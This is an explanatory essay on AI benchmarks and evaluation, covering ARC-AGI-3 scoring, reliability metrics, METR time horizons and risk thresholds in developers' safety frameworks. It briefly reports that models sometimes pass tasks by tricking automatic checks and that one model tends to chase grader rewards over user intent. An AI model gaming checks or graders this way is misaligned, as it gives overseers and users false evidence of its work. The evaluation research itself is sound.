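The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a grid in up to 16 colours and can use up to seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and a player can sometimes pass it by luck. In ls20, random moves win the first level once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, and the designers required that random play succeed at these no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

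ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, which it calls "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts a small risk that they leak. It keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so practice on the public set should help little.

The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, but players don't choose their own goals. They have to work out which goal the designer had in mind, which takes some ingenuity. For someone worried about AI systems pursuing their own aims, the games show only whether a model can recognize a goal and reach it.

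### How the score works

The official score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning between moves does not lower a model's score, however long it takes. For each level, ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions used by first-time human players who completed it. If the number of players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values.

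The score for level *l* depends on the number of actions in the human baseline, *h*, and the number the model used, *a*:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the model completed the first *k*, is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

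Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. The first fraction is a ceiling, so very efficient play on the early levels can't make up for levels the model never finished. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, and a model completes four of them:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
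|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.25 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 3.25/15, or 21.7%. The ceiling of 10/15, or 66.7%, doesn't affect this score. Without the squaring, the same play would have earned 36.7%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a player who needs twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit.

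The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the one above. It limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current scoring page limits a level's score to 1.15, so the limit belongs on the squared value. With the limit there, a model that easily beats the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100%. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more.

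According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation raised the limit from 1.0 on 14 April, and on the same day replaced the second-best human player with the median player as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. In at least one level, a lucky early choice could decide how few actions a player needed, so the second-best result partly measured luck. Also, a player who was well ahead of the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get 100%. The foundation estimates that the two changes raised scores by about half a point.

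It also says that a score of 100% means a model matched or beat the baseline on every level of every game. This has not been quite true since the change, because a model can now offset a slightly inefficient level with very efficient ones.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times as many actions as the baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model must complete each level to reach the next, so one that was slow to understand the game and quick afterwards would also lose what it might have earned on later levels.

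RHAE captures only part of Chollet's formula. The number of actions is a reasonable stand-in for experience, because the player can learn something about the game from each move. The score doesn't include priors, which the designers try to control for by keeping the games new and secret. This works only as long as developers have not trained their models on very similar games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

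At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, Opus 4.6 led the official table with 0.50%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. In July, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

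These are the most comparable figures in the series, though the conditions may have differed. In March, a model's whole reply carried over to the next turn, while the Standard harness carries over the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. It is disputed how much of that score is due to the model, so 62.7% is the safer figure to compare with the earlier ones.

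With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose as it was allowed to reason more, from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. The whole test also cost less at the maximum setting, about $26,000 compared with $48,000 at the medium, because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves and so is called fewer times.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably in its stronger runs. It turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. This is close to what the designers meant by modelling, and it is hard to explain as recalling stored answers.

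When the foundation published its data on human players in the spring, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September the dataset was much weaker evidence for that claim. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had called the residual gap a moving target that needs a new test whenever models catch up. Replacing solved tests makes sense for research, because a solved test no longer shows what is missing, but it is less helpful for judging how worried to be. The designers choose each new version because current models fail it, so a low score at launch partly reflects that choice. How quickly models catch up is more informative. Models took about five years to catch up on ARC-AGI-1, while the leading model passed 60% on ARC-AGI-3 in under six months.

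*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had raised a related doubt in June.

 

This 2026 paper compares definitions of AGI and warns that ARC's may be too narrow, in which case the tests would measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else. The drop from five years to less than six months could mean that models adapt much better than they did, or that developers have become better at building models for this kind of task. The games are kept secret, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

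### A well-educated adult as the yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison with people. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks and Long Phan, who both worked on the definition, are also a senior author and the first author of Humanity's Last Exam, respectively. They evidently see testing expert knowledge and comparing AI with ordinary people as compatible.

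Their yardstick is one educated person, not the combined knowledge of many specialists that sets the human score on Humanity's Last Exam. They divide the mind into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100:

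| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines, is roughly what Chollet's ARC puzzles test. It makes up a tenth of the score on this test, and GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points. GPT-5 did worst at storing new long-term memories, such as remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. The two tests therefore show the gap with ordinary people in different abilities. A developer who solved the memory problem might gain ten points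 on this test but little on a puzzle that takes five minutes.

Chollet drew the opposite lesson from the same psychological theory. He argued that AI tests should leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. He also argued that developers can game human intelligence tests because they know the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues address this gaming problem by describing what a system must be able to do, rather than fixing a set of questions. Anyone can then check the system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition hard to train for, but two testers could give the same model different scores.

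The total also depends on how one averages the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that a person with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually can't function normally, and compares averages that penalize weak spots to different degrees. If we take the square root of each ability's share of its 10 points, average the roots and square the result, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 49%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, it falls to zero because of the missing memory.

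The profile is more useful for judging risk than any of these totals. A model that can't retain what it learned last week will have trouble carrying out a long project alone, unless its harness stores notes for it, but it may still answer a dangerous chemistry question. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level ability, not specialized know-how of economic value, and does not directly predict automation.

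## The case for testing reliability on simple tasks

A high score on an expert exam is a poor guide to how often a model will fail when a firm has it process invoices unsupervised. Kelly and colleagues point out that even models with gold-medal results in a world programming contest make mistakes on routine tasks. They call this the "jagged frontier", a phrase that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used in 2023 for the irregular line between what models can and can't do.

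Users can't tell which tasks a model will do reliably. If it solves a task on Monday and fails a near-copy on Tuesday, they will struggle to decide which work to give it. Benchmark scores usually hide this problem because they count a success on a single attempt, or on the best of several.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose a model has the probability *p* of getting a task right on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do:

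$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If a model succeeds on 97% of attempts, the chance that it fails four times in a row is less than one in a million, so its pass@4 is practically 100%. But the chance that all four attempts succeed is only 88.5%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 4 succeeds | All 4 succeed | All 16 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.2% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
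| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97% | over 99.999% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| 99.9% | over 99.999% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. GPT-4o had less than a 25% chance of handling a shop customer's request correctly in all eight attempts.

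Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some tasks are harder for a model than others. A model that always solves 97 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other three has the same 97% average as in the table, but its pass^4 and pass@4 are also 97%, because repeating a task never changes the result. Comparing the three scores therefore shows whether a model fails at random or fails the same tasks every time.

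### How DeepMind chose the prompts

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit about embarrassing mistakes by new models. They assembled 500 trial prompts from these posts, public lists of failures and elementary school exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as simple arithmetic, everyday physics and following an instruction that goes against a model's usual behavior. They then wrote new prompts, called seeds, that each tested one ability. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts.

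A seed also had to meet three conditions:

- **Simplicity:** the task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- **Relatability:** people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
- **Shock value:** a leading model's failure looks absurd given what else it can do.

In total, 321 seed prompts passed. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 of the 23 abilities. Each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. DeepMind published 112 of the 544 prompts and keeps the rest private. It is also running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that models still get wrong. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the prize is $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise.

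The shock-value condition makes the examples memorable but weakens the link to ordinary use. Firms don't need steaming mugs counted, and a mistake that would cost a firm money, such as copying the wrong date from an invoice, may not look absurd. Because the designers looked for prompts that models fail, the failure rate on the exam is also probably higher than on simple tasks in general. LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity’s First Exam, un test per l’affidabilità degli LLM* (2026) also notes that 544 prompts can't represent every situation in which people use an assistant, and that the results Google publishes about its own test are not an independent evaluation. However, Google does not seem to have favoured its own models, since OpenAI's took the top places.

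### All sixteen answers

On the exam's main score, family pass^4, a model earns credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The model gets no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), no web search and no way to run code.

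DeepMind ran each prompt six times, though the score requires only four attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts out of six, and the method that Yao and colleagues use averages over all of them. DeepMind probably did the same, because the best model's score of 92.4% doesn't match any whole number of families out of 136. If so, the score for one family is:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_i}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

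Here *c* is the number of correct answers out of six on each prompt. One wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 choices leave that answer out.

The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The family score requires 16 right answers. A model with an independent 97% chance on each would get all 16 right only 61.4% of the time, and the top five did much better than that. The 88.5% in the arithmetic above is not comparable to the family scores, because it is for four attempts at one prompt.

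OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. If its mistakes had fallen at random, its family score would have been about 70%. Over six attempts at 544 prompts, 97.8% means about 72 wrong answers. If DeepMind did use the averaging method, those answers must all have come from between 11 and 15 of the 136 families, and Astra got about one answer in four or five wrong on those families.

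Rojas makes a common argument about automation, that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because the errors add up. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half after 23 steps, provided the errors are independent and nobody catches them. But Astra's errors are clustered, so a long job that avoids its weak spots could run for far more than 23 steps without a mistake, while a short job that includes one could fail every few runs. A firm would learn more by running its own task a few hundred times than by estimating the failure rate from average accuracy.

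Weaker models had much lower family scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the lowest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues compare these scores with a looser one, family pass@4, on which the top five models all reached 100%. They call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, and present it as the difference between what a model can do and what it does consistently. The gap ranges from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points.

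That reading depends on how easy the looser score is to get. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model that always fails one of the four variants would still get full credit, and some of the gap would come from tasks the model can't do at all. This matters because developers would presumably fix a missing ability differently from an unreliable one.

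Small changes to a prompt also caused failures in a study from outside Google. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on "cousin prompts", which make nearly the same request, and found that performance fell by up to 61.8%. That is the worst case and doesn't show how much a typical model's performance fell. But the study used a different kind of task and automatically generated variants, so the effect isn't limited to DeepMind's prompts.

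### Mistakes in seeing

Kelly and colleagues class 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image, but models also went wrong at least about twice as often on prompts with images as on text-only prompts.

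Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model reasoning about text can reread the words and check each step, whereas a model that has counted six mugs in an image as five continues reasoning from the wrong number. So paying for more reasoning may be worthwhile for a firm when the work is text, but may help little when it involves photographs or diagrams.

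These results may be worse than what users get from commercial products, because the tests didn't allow tools. A model that can run code can enlarge part of a picture before counting, or sort a list without keeping track of every item itself. DeepMind excluded tools to learn about the model itself, which is reasonable, but users rely on the whole product.

### SimpleBench and the Sunday puzzles

Researchers had already tested models on questions without specialist content. SimpleBench, which the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained released in 2024, has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. One is about how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan after several minutes. It includes many numbers that could be used in a calculation, but the answer is zero because the ice has melted. Nine people without special training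 averaged 83.7%, while the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 41.7%. By late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%, and later models have probably closed the gap.

*PhD Knowledge Not Required*, by Carolyn Jane Anderson, Joydeep Biswas and colleagues (2025), uses about 600 word puzzles from a Sunday programme on the American radio network NPR. The puzzles need only general knowledge, and anyone can check an answer, but most listeners can't solve them quickly, so they are not simple tasks in DeepMind's sense. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 59%. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote that it was giving up and then offered an answer it had already worked out to be wrong. These results are from early 2025, and o1 is several generations old, so the 59% doesn't show how well current models would do.

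Both tests show whether models can solve such questions, and SimpleBench averages over several runs. A model could average 76% by always solving the same 76% of the questions or by solving each question 76% of the time. Humanity's First Exam can distinguish between these two cases.

DeepMind's exam also differs from the ARC tests in how it treats mistakes. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new. A player has to make mistakes to find out the rules, and a few wasted moves lower the score only slightly. DeepMind's exam has nothing to discover, so a wrong answer serves no purpose, and it can lose a model most of its credit for a family.

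### People slip too

People also miscount mugs, so it may be unfair to demand perfection from a model. The exam's human data support this objection. Four people tried each seed question, and according to Faisal, at least three of them answered correctly for every seed in the final set. People averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the top five models scored 96% to 98%.

The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only the seeds, while the models' figures also cover the variants. It probably overstates human accuracy, since the final set includes no seed that two of the four raters got wrong. An average of 90.8% therefore means that, on more than a third of the seeds, exactly one rater was wrong. Some of these raters may have been careless, and some questions may have been unclear. For example, people could disagree about which mugs count in "How many coffee mugs in the forefront".

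The human data show that most people can do the tasks, but not that people do them more reliably than the best models. A figure for single attempts can't be compared with the family score.

A better reply to the objection is that the usual safeguards against human error work less well for Astra, even if Astra makes fewer mistakes than people do. Offices have learned to arrange their work around human error, for example by having a second person check a payment. This works because two people seldom make the same mistake. Astra keeps making the same few kinds of error, so a second copy of it is a poor check on the first, and every firm that uses the model has the same weak spots. People can also often tell when they are tired or unsure, whereas a model may give a wrong count as confidently as a right one.

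### What a reliability score is good for

Of the four risks, the exam bears most directly on failure in ordinary use, but even there it can detect only fairly common failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues argue in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores hide differences that matter a great deal in use. A system that is right 99.9% of the time fails once in 1,000 tasks, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails once in 100,000. A model could be correct on all 3,264 of DeepMind's attempts and still have a failure rate of about one in 1,100, even assuming the attempts are independent. Kim and colleagues say that measuring much rarer failures by ordinary methods takes too many runs to be practical.

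*Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that answer-key errors are pervasive in existing benchmarks and hide models' remaining failures. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and the score alone does not distinguish it from a model that really fails 3% of the time. The paper proposes "platinum benchmarks", with questions that people have carefully checked for errors and ambiguity.

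A model can also answer every simple question correctly and still do something other than what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi writes that the model with the best family score has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants, and tends to do whatever an automatic grader will reward. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. DeepMind's prompts each have one clear request and one right answer, so they would not reveal this failure.

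For misuse, pass@k is often the more relevant number. A criminal who wants to break into a network can try again after a failure and will usually know when an attempt has worked. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The model would be dangerous in that user's hands even though it would be useless to the firm with the invoices. Unreliability gives more protection where each failure is expensive or likely to attract attention, as it may be for someone working with dangerous materials in a laboratory.

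## The case for testing the dangerous task itself

A criminal who wants to break into a company's network needs a model that can work through a long series of steps, notice when a step has failed and try something else. An exam question about hummingbird tendons doesn't test for this. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore prefer to test such work directly. Leading developers have written similar ideas into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as models become more dangerous. They all want to know whether a model can carry out a harmful task, or a task that makes harm possible, and how it compares with the people who do that kind of work.

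Part of the argument is that models often fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes this problem in agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Agents at the time often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string the steps together. They could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, which takes far less expertise than a graduate-level exam.

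In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also criticize benchmarks in general. They argue that many benchmark tasks have no economic value, and that designers often choose tasks because current models fail them, as with Humanity's Last Exam and HellaSwag, an older test of common sense. This makes models look worse beside people than they would on ordinary work. Each benchmark also has its own scale and is soon saturated, so nobody can use it to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. METR's solution is to measure every task by how long it takes a person.

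### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with every result checked by a computer. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer). One of the longest, which takes eight hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

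METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.

Next, the model attempts each task several times. Models sometimes get a passing score by tricking the automatic check, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and correct the results.

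The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

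Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. The curve then gives these predictions:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 86% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 640 minutes | 35% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. A task 2.3 doublings shorter than 320 minutes is about a fifth as long, so the 80% horizon is about 65 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

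By the same formula, the model's 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the firm with the invoices needs something like the 99% figure. For a criminal who can keep retrying, even the 50% horizon may understate what the model can do.

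The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can run without help. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

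### From two seconds to a working week

The 50% horizon of the best models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and found that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024.

Individual figures are less certain than the trend. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes in its January update. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

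The highest figure METR's tasks could support before November was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. The January update had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but there were still too few of the longest tasks. When a model succeeds at most of those, its success rate would fall to 50% only at some length beyond the data, and the curve's estimate of that length is little better than a guess.

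In November METR therefore added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

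The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model that can finish a week of programming may therefore still be a poor judge of which program is worth writing, and that weakness would limit it as an independent researcher.

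Companies can also measure success on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

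Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these show METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures do suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours rather than a week, but part of the difference may come from whose time the two organizations count. METR times people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's own code. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours could then take someone who already knows the project about 2 to 8 hours, which is roughly the length at which OpenAI's agents start to fail more often than they succeed.

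This reconciliation is rough because the ratio comes from a small set of software fixes and OpenAI's hours are estimates, presumably for its own researchers. Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those that required looking for relevant information without being told to. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so the trend may be more reliable than the number of hours.

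### A simulated network and a contest in persuasion

For cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute uses a range, which is a simulated network where a model can attack machines without harming anyone. One of its ranges imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. Many of the steps depend on earlier ones, so the model has to keep track of what it has found and use it later. Counting the completed steps also shows how far a model got before it failed, which a pass-or-fail score would not.

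In the spring of 2026, the Institute's published estimates of how long a human expert would need for the attack ranged from about 14 to 20 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure at the time. The two lengths are not strictly comparable, because METR times paid people on most of its tasks, while the Institute estimated how long the attack would take.

The range is also easier than many real targets, because nobody is defending it and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Taking over the whole network shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly defended company, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

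Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the Institute and the University of Oxford, found in a June 2026 study that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people may tell a researcher that they have changed their minds and then act as before. Using champions and professionals also made the comparison more relevant to risk, because a political campaign or a fraudster can already hire ordinary people. A model as persuasive as an average person would mainly save them money, but one that beats the professionals gives them a level of persuasive skill they could not easily buy before.

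### Whom the safety frameworks name

In May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which the risks from their models would become intolerable unless they took precautions, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Several of these thresholds name a group of people:

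| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| New and more dangerous weapons | Experts | Teams with expert support and moderate resources |
| Faster AI research | OpenAI's own researchers, if each had the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Large, leading research teams, if a model automates or greatly speeds up their work |

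The right way to test whether a model helps people make weapons is to compare what they achieve with the model and without it. The improvement is called uplift, and researchers have measured it for novices in trials of laboratory biology. A model's exam score relative to experts doesn't measure uplift, because even a model that knows more than a professor of virology may add little to what a well-funded team can already do.

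Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with a suitable "base case" to decide whether it increases risk a little or a lot. The answer can depend on which base case is chosen. A new model may add a great deal of risk compared with what a person could do with only a search engine, but very little compared with what that person could do with last year's model. If each model is compared only with the one before it, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any of them looking serious.

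For AI research, the threshold concerns how much faster a company's staff make progress. METR studied this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though with great uncertainty.

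Anthropic's staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. But thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This was her own reading of the policy, and if even METR's staff have to interpret whether a company has crossed a threshold, the wording leaves the company a good deal of room for interpretation.

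### From benchmark scores to estimates of damage

Risk also depends on who would use a model, how often, and how much harm would follow, so a threshold for what the model can do isn't enough to estimate it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate these other factors for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

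Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 6%, the expected damage more than doubles to $108 million, even though no single factor rises by more than 50%.

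Murray and colleagues first used past attacks and reports on criminal groups to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if a model could do tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible damage for each type of attack.

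In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. A model that could reliably do every task on both benchmarks raised it much further. No single factor explained most of the increase.

These results depend on the experts' judgment about what a benchmark score means for a real attacker, and their estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The results are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most. The nine experts also covered only one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models stand in for experts, and the models tended to predict less uplift than the people did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that critics can point to the specific estimate they think is wrong, which is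 hard to do when a company only calls a risk "moderate".

### Cost, missing timings and withheld evidence

Testing whole tasks is expensive. For the original study, people spent 2,529 hours on METR's tasks. Testing one new model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check for cheating. METR has skipped several well-known models and gives priority to tests that inform assessments of risk. Closed exams are cheap enough to run on every new model, so they are still useful for spotting a sudden jump that deserves closer study.

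Human timings quickly become more expensive as tasks get longer. In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. At that rate, three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts and up to 240 hours of paid work. Even in the original study, METR had no human timings for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates. Counting only successes may also make a task look shorter than it is for a typical professional, because slower workers may be more likely to give up.

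Kwa and colleagues reply that such errors affect the trend less than they affect any single model's horizon. If the tasks are too easy, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate stays about the same. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks, though the horizon there doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to study other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found exponential growth there too, but from very different starting points. We therefore can't use a model's horizon on software tasks to infer how long a task it could manage in a biology laboratory.

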